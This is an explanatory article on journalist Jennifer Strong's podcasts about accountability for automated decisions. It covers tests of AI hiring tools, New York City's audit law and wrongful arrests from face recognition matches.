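# Jennifer Strong's journalism on who answers for decisions made by AI

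## Who is Jennifer Strong, and what has she reported on?

Jennifer Strong is an American audio journalist who has covered artificial intelligence since 2017. She took up the subject at The Wall Street Journal, where she created the podcast The Future of Everything. She then created In Machines We Trust for the magazine MIT Technology Review and hosted it from August 2020 to the summer of 2023. Since then she has run SHIFT, a weekly podcast on automation that the public radio distributor PRX carries. Her subjects have included fighter pilots, ransomware and satellites over farmland, but she keeps returning to the question of who has to answer for it when software judges a person wrongly.

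In December 2020, in CyberWire's *We don't know what we need, until we do with facial recognition*, Strong said that judges don't build algorithms and the people who build them aren't judges. She asked whose job it is to regulate algorithms, or even to disclose them, and had no answer. Stating her question precisely takes four terms, and one ordinary case illustrates them all.

### An applicant who never hears why

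Suppose a woman applies for an office job through one of the big job sites. Hilke Schellmann, an investigative reporter at New York University who worked with Strong on stories about hiring, explained in WNYC's *AI in the Job Market* that software usually searches each résumé for keywords and may compare it with the job description. Some employers use it because they get thousands of applications and want them ranked. This applicant ranks low, so nobody opens her résumé. She gets a form letter or no reply, and can't tell whether a recruiter thought poorly of her or a program failed to find a keyword.

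An *automated decision* is a judgement about a person, such as whom to interview or arrest, that software makes or strongly shapes. The definition includes "strongly shapes" because a recruiter may make the final choice but never look below the software's top fifty names. Strong told CyberWire that AI "decides who goes to jail on some level", then corrected herself to say that it helps inform whom the police arrest and who gets bail. Her other examples were mortgages, college places and whether a student seems to be cheating in an exam. The hiring episodes of MIT Technology Review's *In Machines We Trust* opened with the claim that software had almost certainly reviewed any recent job application, in most cases before a person saw it.

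*AI accountability* means being able to say who must explain, correct and pay for the harm an automated decision causes. Here it might be the employer, the job site or the firm that wrote the ranking software. Each could plausibly blame another, since the employer didn't write the program, the firm didn't write the job description, and the site only passed along a list. In *Announcing the 2023 AI Accountability Fellows* (2023), the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism and is separate from the Pulitzer Prizes, says it wants reporters to ask how the systems work, who exercises power, who benefits and who gets hurt. Those questions would lead a reporter to the applicant and to the companies that gained from turning her away cheaply. They wouldn't settle what anybody owes her, which is a matter for law at least as much as for journalism.

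An *audit* is a structured check of whether a system does what its makers claim and whether it treats groups of people differently. An auditor might feed the ranking software pairs of résumés that differ only in a first name, or in a year away from work, and compare the ranks. The auditor would also check whether the people ranked highest turn out to be better at the job. Software can pass one of these checks and fail the other. For example, a program that ranked applicants at random would treat every group alike but wouldn't identify the better workers. An applicant can't run these checks herself because she has only one résumé and one result, but specialists can. Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan has made testing AI systems the long-term focus of his research and has written an introduction for non-experts, *Auditing AI*, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Incoming 2026-27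 BKC Fellows* (2026).

*Disclosure* means telling people that an organisation used software to judge them, and how. In Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?*, the researcher Brian Jabarian describes job interviews in which the AI introduces itself as an AI and candidates learn that human recruiters will review the conversation. This tells a candidate that software is involved, but not what might count against her. The woman with the low-ranked résumé doesn't even know that software ranked her, so she can't challenge the ranking or ask anyone to audit it.

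### From public radio to SHIFT

Strong worked in radio news before she took up these questions. In a 2024 interview with Big Valley Marketing, *Jennifer Strong, Executive Editor and Host of SHIFT Podcast*, she said she had worked at WAMU, the Washington public radio station, as an audio engineer, reporter, producer and eventually news editor. For a time she also produced a weekend show on business and personal finance for NPR, the national network. She later worked on national security projects for PRI, another public broadcaster. She said public radio took its rules and ethics very seriously and taught her to be "really careful".

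Strong worked for The Wall Street Journal twice. In the mid-2000s she anchored its radio news and made what she calls the paper's first podcast, a technology briefing. She argued that it made little sense to read articles aloud to subscribers who had read them the day before, and suggested asking the reporters what they had left out. She returned in 2015 and was soon publishing seven podcasts a day. By 2017 she wanted to do something new and cover AI and quantum computing, which were conventionally considered "radio death". When The Future of Everything launched, she was its only staff member. She hosted and mixed the show, picked the music and inserted the ads, and her boss edited it. The third season won a Webby, and the credits in Webby Awards' *The Future of Everything (Season 3)* (2019) list other staff, including the producers Anthony Green and Emma Cillekens, who both later produced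 her next show.

Strong pitched that show at a conference to Gideon Lichfield, then editor-in-chief of MIT Technology Review, as "the Planet Money of AI", after the NPR programme that explains economics through stories. The magazine had a tiny newsroom and no way to publish audio, so she had to set that up as well as make the programme. She eventually made three shows there. MIT Technology Review's *Jennifer Strong* lists the other two as The Extortion Economy, made with the investigative newsroom ProPublica, and Curious Coincidence.

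In Machines We Trust ended in the summer of 2023, when newsrooms were laying off staff and publishers were cancelling many podcasts. Strong told Big Valley Marketing that the team lost their jobs at about the same time as a review appeared in The New York Times. Public radio had already offered the show a distribution deal, which she accepted and used for a new programme, SHIFT, with the same team. MIT kept the old feed, through which listeners' apps received new episodes, so SHIFT had to build its audience from scratch. The team worked on it unpaid for the first year. In 2024 she estimated that SHIFT was about half the size of its predecessor. By June 2026 it had released 146 episodes on what Strong (2023), in *SHIFT*, calls "the far-reaching impact of automation on our daily lives".

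A Pulitzer Center fellowship paid for Strong's slower work. In September 2023 the center chose her as one of eight AI Accountability Fellows, its second group, who would receive funding, mentoring and training to spend ten months investigating how AI affected their communities. The announcement quoted the center's executive editor, Marina Walker Guevara, who contrasted the fellows' work on "actual harms and opportunities" with other people's "futuristic doomsday scenarios" (Pulitzer Center, 2023). Strong's main product from the grant was a one-hour documentary for NPR stations whose title, The Race to Superintelligence, fits a little awkwardly with that contrast. Her description of it is more down to earth. She told Big Valley Marketing that most people don't feel they know enough to take part in decisions about AI, and that she wanted to give them permission to ask what it is and which parts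 of the present moment are new. She planned further hour-long programs on hiring and probably on face recognition, and said the fellowship mostly meant having grant money to pursue these stories.

### How the programmes are made

Strong records in the field when she can, partly because of an old rule at the Journal. Radio producers often use a "tape sync", in which someone records the guest in person while the host interviews them by phone. The Journal at first didn't allow this, on the grounds that she couldn't vouch for sound she hadn't heard and recorded herself. She also disliked the paper's studios, which suited AM radio better than earbuds. So she went to laboratories, factory floors and fishing boats, and taped the compressor of an unfinished quantum computer.

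In the most extreme case, Strong flew over the Pacific in an experimental fighter plane, where she and a former Top Gun pilot fought mock battles against AI. Red 6, the company behind it, wants pilots to train against simulated opponents that appear in their view of the real sky. Strong told MIT Sloan Management Review's *Artificial Intelligence Podcasts With Jennifer Strong* that she couldn't take the company's word that the display worked. Her phone screen is hard to read on a sunny pavement, so she doubted that a virtual jet would be visible at sunset. A flight like this can show that a display works on that day, with the company's own pilot at the controls. Finding out whether trainees learn more from it, or crash less, would take something much closer to an audit.

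Strong's team also tries products on air, which lets listeners learn things that a press release would leave out. In the hiring episodes, the team played the computer games that some employers use to screen applicants, and Strong and Schellmann tested interview software.

Other episodes depend more on what guests choose to tell. While at MIT Technology Review, Strong began *I Was There When*, an oral history project in which people describe at length the turning points in computing they witnessed. She has continued it in *SHIFT* and hopes to place the recordings in a museum. The format is better suited to recording memories than to settling disputes. In May 2025, Strong added an instalment on how to tell whether someone online is human. Her guest was Adrian Ludwig, chief architect at Tools for Humanity, who was working on a possible solution himself, so what he says about it should be read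 as a participant's claim rather than the programme's finding.

Some episodes of Strong's podcasts were recorded at live events. MIT Technology Review's *In Machines We Trust* carried tapings from the magazine's own events, including a conversation with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that was led by Will Douglas Heaven, one of the magazine's editors, rather than by Strong. SHIFT has taped at Boston University's School of Public Health and in a Manhattan bookshop. Strong won't take a fee to host someone's event and then put them on the air, because, as she told Big Valley Marketing, "that's not how journalism works". She also doesn't send guests her questions beforehand, because she considers that an ethics violation and wants their honest reaction. These are sensible rules against bought or rehearsed answers, but they can't make up for the lack of a second source in most stage interviews.

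### A journalist who asks what listeners would ask

Strong told MIT Sloan Management Review that she is "in no way a technologist". She told CyberWire that her background was in covering policy for public radio, where a reporter might be sent to cover a budget that means a great deal to some listeners and nothing to others, so she would find the people it affected. She covers AI the same way. When she doesn't understand something, she asks, with "no ego" about it, because she assumes many of her listeners won't understand it either.

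The team chooses subjects in a similar way. Strong told the podcast MetaPod that they begin by wondering how AI is being used in areas such as retail or HR, and that what they find "surprises even us". Starting from a shop or an HR department rather than a new model is a good way to find automated decisions, because retailers and employers sort people. It also biases the selection, since a tool that does something startling makes a better episode than one that works as advertised. The episodes therefore aren't a reliable measure of how often such software fails.

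Strong can get a company to explain its product by asking good, plain questions, but she has relied on others to find out whether the explanation is true, which often takes months of reporting and sometimes a laboratory.

### Who does what

MIT Technology Review's farewell credits list Strong and Cillekens as the creators of In Machines We Trust, with support from Lichfield and another editor, Michael Reilly. Cillekens and Green produced the show over the three years. Strong hosted it, and often reported and produced as well. For example, an episode on farming credits Strong, Cillekens and Green with both reporting and producing.

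For the 2021 hiring investigation, by contrast, the credits reproduced by the podcast directory Play Podcasts list Schellmann as the reporter; Strong, Cillekens, Green and the journalist Karen Hao as the producers; and Reilly as the editor. NYU Journalism's *In Machines We Trust* also lists the four episodes as Schellmann's reporting, along with four print articles she wrote with Sheridan Wall.

Short biographies confuse the investigation with the whole podcast. The one in NPR's *AI is screening your resume. Here's how to make it past the bots* (2025) credits Schellmann with creating "a four-part investigative podcast, In Machines We Trust", but the show had dozens of other episodes. The mistake probably arose because the magazine presented the four-part investigation under the name of the whole show. Strong's own accounts can mislead in the opposite direction. She told Big Valley Marketing,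 "We were testing products over at NYU", which was true, but she didn't name her "reporting partner", so a listener could easily think the investigation was Strong's.

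## What happened when her programme tested hiring software?

The hiring investigation came out in four episodes between 23 June and 4 August 2021. In the second, a program for rating applicants' English gave Schellmann 6 out of 9 for answers she read aloud in German. The other three cover job-matching sites, the games that some employers make applicants play, and the ways applicants try to get past the software.

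### The four episodes

The first episode is about the sites that match job seekers with employers. In *Hired by an algorithm*, Schellmann (2021) spoke with the people behind them, including the chief executives of ZipRecruiter and CareerBuilder and a former LinkedIn vice president, John Jersin. Matching software affects which openings job seekers see and which candidates employers see, and Schellmann reported that such algorithms have a history of skewing those opportunities by gender and race. Someone can therefore miss out on a job without ever applying for it, and so have no rejection to question. Schellmann and Wall's companion article, published by MIT Technology Review alongside the series, reported that LinkedIn's matching AI was biased and that the company responded with more AI.

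The second episode, MIT Technology Review's *Want a job?* (2021), is about AI interview software, which asks an applicant questions by phone or video and scores the answers. The team interviewed the chief executives of HireVue and MyInterview, which sell such software, and outsiders such as Cathy O'Neil, who runs a firm that audits algorithms. Then they tried some of the software themselves.

The third episode, MIT Technology Review's *Playing the job market* (2021), was about hiring games. AstraZeneca and Kraft Heinz were among the employers using them, according to getAbstract's *Playing the Job Market*, a summary of the episode. The makers said their games could measure qualities such as attention, creativity, resilience and appetite for risk. Employers mostly used them to fill entry-level jobs, where applicants have little work experience to judge. The episode also covered who might get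 left behind, and its guests included Henry Claypool, a former director of the US health department's Office on Disability. One worry is that a timed game could measure how quickly someone sees a screen or presses a key, even if the job requires neither.

The same episode has a good example of an employer checking a product before using it. Nathaniel Glasser, an employment lawyer, recalled a start-up whose games put women at a disadvantage in several rounds of trials. In the excerpt his firm, Epstein Becker Green, published as *Nathaniel Glasser Discusses How AI Hiring Tools Pose Risks to Workforce Equality*, he said that changes to the inputs, the traits and the algorithm itself didn't give anyone confidence that the problem would go away. The employer dropped the games and bought something else. Glasser was confident that the start-up had since learned from its mistakes. This is one lawyer's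 memory of one case, but the employer did look for the problem before any applicant could lose a job over it. The testing was a private arrangement between a buyer and a seller, and the start-up went on to do well in the market.

The last episode, *Beating the AI hiring machines* (Schellmann, 2021), covered the applicants' side. Schellmann interviewed Jamaal Eggleston, who teaches job seekers at a Brooklyn charity called The HOPE Program, along with the head of a résumé-coaching company and the director of New York University's careers centre. The episode also used clips from online videos promising to teach people how to pass a HireVue interview. If such coaching works, an applicant's score partly reflects whether they could find a coach, which is easier for university students than for most people.

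### The interview in German

Schellmann and Wall described the main test in MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found*. They used two products, MyInterview and Curious Thing, as an employer would, which mattered because an employer's account shows the scores.

They uploaded a fake advertisement for an office administrator and researcher, then selected the traits they wanted in a candidate. On Curious Thing, these included humility, adaptability and resilience. On MyInterview, they chose characteristics such as attention to detail, ranked them by importance, and picked the questions that would appear on screen while the applicant recorded her answers on video.

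Schellmann then applied for the job. Curious Thing interviewed her by phone. She answered normally, in English, and the software gave her 8.5 out of 9 for English competency. She took the interview again and answered every question by reading from the German Wikipedia entry on psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits. She got 6 out of 9, and another 6 when she repeated the test.

On MyInterview she read the same entry aloud. The software produced a personality assessment and a match score, the percentage by which an applicant fits the profile the employer chose. Hers was 73%, which put her in the top half of the people the reporters had asked to apply. MyInterview also gives employers a transcript. Hers began "So humidity is desk a beat-up. Sociology, does it iron?" because the software had taken the German sounds for English words.

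Clayton Donnelly, a psychologist working with MyInterview, replied that the algorithm had drawn her personality traits from her voice rather than from the content of her answers. By his account, the nonsense in the transcript hadn't affected the score. Han Xu, cofounder and chief technology officer of Curious Thing, wrote in an email that nobody had tested the system in German before and that the result was an "extremely valuable data point" for the company's research.

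Fred Oswald, a professor of organisational psychology at Rice University, rejected the idea behind Donnelly's explanation. He told MIT Technology Review that employers "really can't use intonation as data for hiring", because it isn't a fair, reliable or valid guide to personality. He also objected that personality is hard to judge from open-ended answers, which is why many personality tests make people choose from a set of options. That objection would apply even to software that understood every word. Oswald thought AI might help make interviews more structured, but he doubted that the data and the designs were good enough yet.

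Xu's reply misses the point a little. A test of English should give a very low score to somebody who speaks none of it, even though it's fair to say that the company hadn't planned for answers in German, which few applicants for an English-speaking job will give. The score fell from 8.5 to 6, so the software detected some difference between the two performances, but it wasn't measuring competence in English. An employer who saw a 6 couldn't tell whether the applicant spoke decent English or none. Getting the same 6 twice also makes a one-off glitch less likely.

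MyInterview hadn't offered the match score as a measure of English, so the result supports a narrower conclusion, that an applicant can score well without saying anything relevant to the questions. Donnelly more or less conceded this in his explanation. An employer who opened the transcript would have noticed the problem at once, but the percentages are meant to save employers from having to do that.

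One woman's handful of interviews can't show how many real applicants either product harmed, or whether it harmed some groups more than others. A German accent might raise a score while another accent lowers it, and finding out would take many speakers giving the same answers. Learning what employers did with the scores would take hiring records. Studies on that scale now exist, including one described by the HR information company Brightmine. It covered 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers, all of which used algorithms from a single vendor. The researchers found "substantial evidence of racial disparities", but they studied how software screened applications, so their result can't be applied to two interview products from 2021.

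Schellmann and Wall granted that these systems may reduce bias and find better candidates than human interviewers do. Their example was Mark Gray, who had started using video interviews from a German company, Retorio, because hiring managers form biases while making small talk. He treated its evaluation as one piece of evidence among several and asked, reasonably, whether people were any better at judging character. But Bavarian Public Broadcasting had found that Retorio's algorithm assessed candidates differently when they changed the video background or put on glasses. Retorio's managing director, Christoph Hohenberger, replied that the product was "an assisting tool" and not an automatic filter. That may well describe how Gray used it, but it doesn't explain why glasses should affect an assessment.

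### Strong's version in 2024

Three years later, Strong told the story differently in an interview with Big Valley Marketing. She said that when the German answers scored well, the team wondered whether the software was advanced enough to translate them. A lab assistant tried it in Chinese and also got "pretty great scores". They asked experts at several universities whether cognates, words that resemble each other across languages, might explain the results. Then they called the chief executive, who laughed and said the program was checking "vocal confidence", meaning how confident the speaker was that she spoke good English. He added that his customers were happy because they were hiring people they wouldn't otherwise have considered, which made Strong wonder whether those people spoke English.

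None of this is in the published article. In that version, the chief technology officer replies by email about the English score and doesn't mention confidence. The closest match is Donnelly's remark about voice, but that was about MyInterview's personality scores. Strong may have mixed up the two companies. Or she may have been remembering a conversation that wasn't printed, since the team interviewed MyInterview's chief executive for the episode. The article is more reliable, because Schellmann and Wall wrote it at the time, named the people who replied and published screenshots of the scores.

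The difference matters because Strong drew a lesson from her version. She said hiring software was supposed to stop "the most confident dude in the room" from getting the job, but was rewarding him again with a computer's authority behind the result. That would be a serious flaw, but the published test doesn't establish it because nobody compared a confident speaker with a hesitant one.

### Who checks the software

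When the series came out, companies could generally decide whether to have their hiring software audited. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) quoted Rumman Chowdhury, who had founded an auditing company, as estimating that only 10 to 20 reputable firms did such work. Auditors told The Markup that companies didn't want the scrutiny, or the legal trouble that might follow if an audit found a problem they couldn't fix. A company that pays for its own audit can choose what the auditor looks at.

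Schellmann and Wall reported that many of the hiring tools had not been independently tested and that their makers were reluctant to share details of how they worked. Employers, like applicants, therefore often couldn't tell whether the scores were accurate. A few months before the series, MIT Technology Review's *Auditors Are Testing Hiring Algorithms for Bias, but There's No Easy Fix* (2021) reported that even audits can overlook some kinds of bias and may be unable to confirm that a tool picks the best candidates.

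The first episode described a hiring program that favoured people who had played lacrosse in high school, a criterion that rejected applicants would have had no way to guess. *What's the Deal with Algorithmic Discrimination*, on the labour-law blog OnLabor, explains that such software looks for patterns in past hiring data, so if earlier decisions were biased, its forecasts will repeat the bias. This particular program had found that the two best predictors of success were playing lacrosse and being named Jared. Both are more common among affluent white men, so the program could favour them without any data on race.

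### New York City requires audits

New York City tried to make audits compulsory through Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021 and the city began to enforce in July 2023. Consumer Reports' *New Research* cites Schellmann's score of 6 out of 9 among the concerns behind the law, but doesn't show that her test persuaded any council member.

The city's law requires employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to have them independently audited every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the software. The auditor mainly calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. For example, if the software passes 50 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 40/50, or 0.8. In US discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a customary sign that something needs investigating.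 The law requires employers to report the ratio but doesn't forbid a low one.

The auditor must calculate these figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law requires no further assessment, so an auditor could follow the rules and never find out that an English score doesn't measure English. The required categories also leave out age, which can matter. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) summarises an audit of a public employment service, covering about 497,000 records, in which overall parity hid disparities by age and salary.

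Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society checked whether employers were complying with the law. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers couldn't tell whether the other employers were breaking the law, a result they called "null compliance", because an employer largely decides for itself whether the law applies. The law covers software only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use the same program, and only the one that admitted to relying on it heavily would need an audit.

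Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad ratio, because it might invite a discrimination case that costs much more than the fines. The fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which the researchers put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8, which could mean that the software was fair or that employers with worse figures didn't publish them. The law also puts its duties on employers, but most of them lease their software, and usually neither they nor their auditors can see the vendor's training data.

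Later checks didn't find much improvement. Gerchick and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, looked for every public audit under the law and had found 44 reports by November 2024. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticised how the city handled complaints and found that its reviews of employers' compliance were inaccurate. The problems with complaints are especially damaging because enforcement depends on applicants to complain, and they often can't tell whether the law covers the software that judged them. Schellmann had already told the HR association SHRM that the law was "absolutely toothless". She joined Strong again as a guest on SHIFT in January 2026.

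### AI interviews that led to more job offers

The best evidence in favour of AI interviews comes from an experiment in the Philippines. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that received about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Of the applicants assigned to a human, 8.70% got a job offer, compared with 9.73% of those assigned to the AI, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month.

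The company's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI. When asked afterwards, 3.30% of applicants in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those who had talked to a human. This supports what Schellmann and Wall had acknowledged about human bias, although the figures reflect what applicants perceived, not whom the recruiters turned down. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the productivity of the people hired didn't decline.

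These results don't contradict the German test, because the software was used differently. In 2021 the programs scored applicants, whereas in the Philippines the AI asked the questions and a human recruiter reviewed the conversation and decided whether to make an offer. Applicants also took a separate standardised language test, which recruiters weighted more heavily when the AI had done the interview. An applicant who recited Wikipedia in German would therefore have faced both the recruiter's review and the language test.

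The experiment covered one recruitment company, one country and one kind of work. Jabarian later took an unpaid advisory post with the company, which he disclosed, and the company had no part in the analysis. The voice agent had technical difficulties in 7% of interviews, and 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI.

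## What did her programme report about face recognition?

In Machines We Trust began with face recognition on 12 August 2020, ten months before the hiring series. MIT Technology Review's *When an Algorithm Gets It Wrong* (2020) was about Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after software misidentified him. Strong reported and produced it with Tate Ryan-Mosley and Emma Cillekens. The team eventually made eight episodes on face recognition, four about policing and four about shops, housing and other places where people might not expect it.

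### The arrest of Robert Williams

Somebody stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit in October 2018, according to a deposition from Williams's later lawsuit, published by the civil liberties group ACLU (2024). Police arrested Williams on 9 January 2020. Strong told CyberWire that they phoned him at work and ordered him to turn himself in, but he thought it was a crank call. When he got home, they blocked his car in the driveway. Democracy Now! reported that his wife and their daughters, aged two and five, watched the arrest.

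Williams spent the night in jail before anyone told him what he was accused of, and police held him for 30 hours in all. The county prosecutor, Kym Worthy, dropped the case and apologised. In a statement quoted in Boggs Center's *Facing Technology*, she said the case "should not have been issued based on the DPD [Detroit Police Department] investigation". By then it had cost Williams thousands of dollars in legal fees and he had taken time off work, according to National Geographic's *The battle for the soul of artificial intelligence*.

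A search like the one that led to Williams starts with a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. The software converts the face into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for each stored photograph and returns the closest matches. Unless the operator sets a strict minimum similarity score, the software will return somebody even if the person in the picture isn't in the database. Strong pointed out that the technology works best on a well-lit face looking straight at the camera, which a camera on a shop ceiling seldom captures.

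Large databases make false matches more likely. Suppose software wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons. A search of a million photographs would turn up about ten innocent people, and software with a tenth of that error rate would turn up about one.

A match is therefore a lead for detectives to check. Strong said several people had given her the same comparison: if she phoned the police to say she thought her neighbour had committed a crime, they shouldn't simply arrest the neighbour. The Detroit police did take a further step, showing a line-up that included Williams's photograph to a security contractor, who picked him. But she had seen only a video of the theft, so, much like the software, she was choosing the face that looked most like the one on screen. Her choice added very little evidence, and finding out where Williams had been that day would have added more.

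Officers may also trust a match too much. In early 2019, police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks in a shoplifting case after a false match. He told WHYY's *Biased Intelligence* that the police kept saying, "You know the computer's not going to lie." Unlike the suspect, Parks didn't have pierced ears. After spending ten days in jail, he found a photo on his phone of a receipt from a Western Union half an hour's drive from the crime. It was issued within about 15 minutes of the crime. Most people wouldn't have such good evidence of where they were on an ordinary day months earlier.

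### Why it mattered that police told him

According to the episode summary in MIT Technology Review's *What happens when an algorithm gets it wrong?*, the case was odd because police told Williams they had used face recognition. Strong told CyberWire that the disclosure was "kind of an accident". No federal law required police to tell him. Four months before the arrest, The New York Times' *Facial Recognition Technology Public Housing Prompts Backlash* (2019) reported that the federal government didn't regulate the software in any way.

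If a defendant knows about a search, their lawyer can ask how clear the original picture was, whether anyone edited it, which other people the software suggested and how high each of them scored. The lawyer can also find out whether the witness chose from a line-up that police had built around the match. If the search isn't disclosed, the case file may show only that a witness identified the defendant. The lawyer would probably then attack the witness's memory and never question the software, even though its match was the reason the witness saw the defendant's photograph. Parks didn't know at first that software had led the police to him.

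The ACLU describes Williams's arrest as the first *known* one in the United States to result from a false match, but Parks's came about a year earlier. News Beat's *Racist AI* tells of Michael Oliver, another man from the Detroit area, whom police arrested over an alleged phone theft six months before Williams. They took more than a month to drop the charges, and Oliver lost his job and his car. Lists of wrongful arrests therefore depend partly on how often people find out about the software, and nobody can work out an error rate from them.

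Strong's other two guests in the first episode were Peter Fussey, of the University of Essex, and Hamid Khan, who founded the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which campaigns against police surveillance in Los Angeles. Fussey had co-written an independent review of the London police's trials of live face recognition, in which cameras scan a crowd for people on a watchlist. The reviewers could confirm only 8 of the system's 42 matches as correct. *Police Surveillance in Los Angeles* (Khan and Ugarte, 2023) discusses the colonial legacy of surveillance technologies. More accurate software could address Fussey's finding about matches, but not an objection to the police watching a neighbourhood at all.

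### What police use it for, and under whose rules

The other three police episodes covered Clearview AI, the differences between police departments and the debate over regulation. Strong told CyberWire that departments in large and small towns were reaching different conclusions, with no overarching policy. Some used Clearview, which compares a suspect's face with pictures people have posted on social media. Others thought that was wrong, and some built their own databases.

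They also disagreed about what an officer may put into the software. In New York, police couldn't get a match for a man who had stolen beer, so they searched with a picture of a celebrity he resembled. (Strong remembered the celebrity as Woody Allen, but it was Woody Harrelson.) This eventually led them to the man they wanted. But such a search finds people who look like Woody Harrelson, and it's a matter of luck whether one of them is the thief.

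Still, the police have a reasonable case for using face recognition. Without it, a clear picture of a stranger is of little use unless somebody recognises them, and human witnesses also make mistakes, sometimes with great confidence. If detectives treat a match like an anonymous tip and look for independent evidence, an innocent person may only have to answer a few questions. Williams's arrest is a stronger argument against skipping that work than against ever running the search.

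Strong reported that Detroit responded by limiting face recognition to violent crimes. This reserves the technology for cases where an arrest does the most good, but it also means that a false match exposes an innocent person to a much more serious charge.

The fourth episode, "Who Owns Your Face?", covered regulation. Strong had interviewed the founders of several companies, including the Moscow firm behind a live system with 100,000 cameras that read roughly a billion faces a month. The system's creator told her it was up to people to decide what kind of world they wanted to live in. She said Clearview took much the same position, that it would do what everybody told it to and maybe somebody would regulate it. Strong was sceptical, and suggested that the "dreamers and techno-optimists" who build things shouldn't also have to regulate themselves. She cited researchers at Georgetown Law who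 wondered whether companies calling for regulation wanted it, or just wanted to know the rules in time to plan around them.

The founders' answer assumes the public knows what there is to decide. Even Strong, who covered face recognition for a living, hadn't known that the toll booths she regularly drove through were using it.

### Shops, shelters and stadiums

The second series covered the use of the same technology by landlords, shops and sports teams. Strong's example from retail was a shopper whose face sets off an alert because it resembles one in a database of shoplifters. An arrested person at least gets a lawyer and a hearing, but no court reviews that database. "Attention, shoppers" covered the AI behind shop cameras. The Markup's *Face Scanning and the Freedom to Be Stupid in Public* (2023) describes later reporting by the journalist Kashmir Hill, who found stores, including supermarkets,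 using face recognition to eject alleged shoplifters.

Hill also reported on Madison Square Garden's owner, which used the technology to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing it. Some missed Knicks games and others missed a Mariah Carey concert. The software had identified them correctly, but they objected to what the company did with the match and took their complaint to court.

The episode on housing and social services covered a harder case. Podchaser's *No face no service* lists among its guests a lawyer from the Detroit Justice Center and Fabian Rogers, an advocate with the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project. Strong told CyberWire that a homeless shelter might want the software because staff need to know who is coming in, for everyone's safety, and many of them have no documents. Shelters in Calgary had used it for some time. For someone with no papers, a face scan could be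 the quickest way to get help. But a person who must choose between a scan and a night outside isn't giving meaningful consent. One remedy is to guarantee an alternative. According to Fast Company's *In Texas, facial recognition is becoming a way of life* (2022), New York's city council was considering a bill that would make landlords offer tenants physical keys.

Consent is also difficult in public places. Strong walked through London with a source who explained that different rules could apply to data from her face in a park and in the shopping centre beside it. Two episodes from 2023 also covered this problem (Chartable, 2023). One compared how city sensors are used in Iran and in Las Vegas, where Strong's team interviewed the city's chief innovation officer. Residents can't very well avoid the streets the way they can avoid buying a smart speaker, so the city is responsible for setting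 limits.

The other episode followed Eileen Guo's investigation for MIT Technology Review into how pictures taken by a Roomba robot vacuum, including one of a woman on the toilet, ended up on Facebook. The vacuums were test models, and the people using them had agreed to data collection, though some told Guo they felt misled. The manufacturer, iRobot, had sent the images to a contractor, Scale AI, whose workers labelled them to train the software. The testers' consent doesn't settle who must answer for a leak that happened after iRobot shared the images with another company.

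### When the software works

Strong's view of accuracy changed over these years. She told Big Valley Marketing that she had spent four years talking about how face recognition didn't work on dark skin or on women. There was good evidence for this. WHYY cites a 2019 study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, which found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian American and African American faces. Training data is one likely cause, because a system trained mostly on pictures of white people will be worse at telling other people apart.

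The pandemic gave Strong a reason to be more careful about predicting that a technology would fail. In 2020, researchers she knew were sure that face recognition wouldn't work on people in masks. She told MIT Sloan Management Review that it took about 90 days to work everywhere. One Russian group's software could recognise a masked face, check how well the mask fitted, identify the person and read their number plate, all at the same time.

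Then, in the summer of 2023, she went to Rwanda and met women who were building face recognition systems that "absolutely worked" on the people there. She called it a "full circle moment". She gave no error rates, so her account is evidence that such systems exist, but it doesn't show how accurate they are. It is consistent with the 2019 study, which the computer scientist Ed Felten told WHYY had found large differences between algorithms, with some having much less trouble with people of colour than others. What Strong saw in Rwanda counts against the claim that the technology can't work on dark skin, but it doesn't show that the program a particular American detective uses works on dark skin.

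Software accurate enough to reject Williams's photograph would have spared him. But greater accuracy only addresses the objection that the software picks the wrong person. A defendant would still need to know about the search in order to challenge it, and somebody would still have to answer for the remaining mistakes. Better software can also make the problem of consent worse, because a camera that recognises people through masks makes it harder to go to a clinic, a protest or an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting unnoticed.

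The second series also included an episode on citizens who used face recognition to identify police officers. 404 Media's *This Site Unmasks Cops With Facial Recognition* describes a later website that instantly gives a Los Angeles officer's name and salary from a picture. Some people will welcome that as a way of holding the police to account, but the officers didn't consent to being identified either.

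### Lawsuits and laws since the series

Williams sued the City of Detroit, its police chief and a detective, the defendants named in another deposition published by the ACLU (2024). He didn't sue the maker of the software. The city settled in June 2024 and paid him $300,000. It also agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone, or on a line-up that came straight from one, and that it would review cases going back to 2017 in which officers had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. The rule on line-ups is probably the most useful part, because the line-up had made a weak lead look like evidence.

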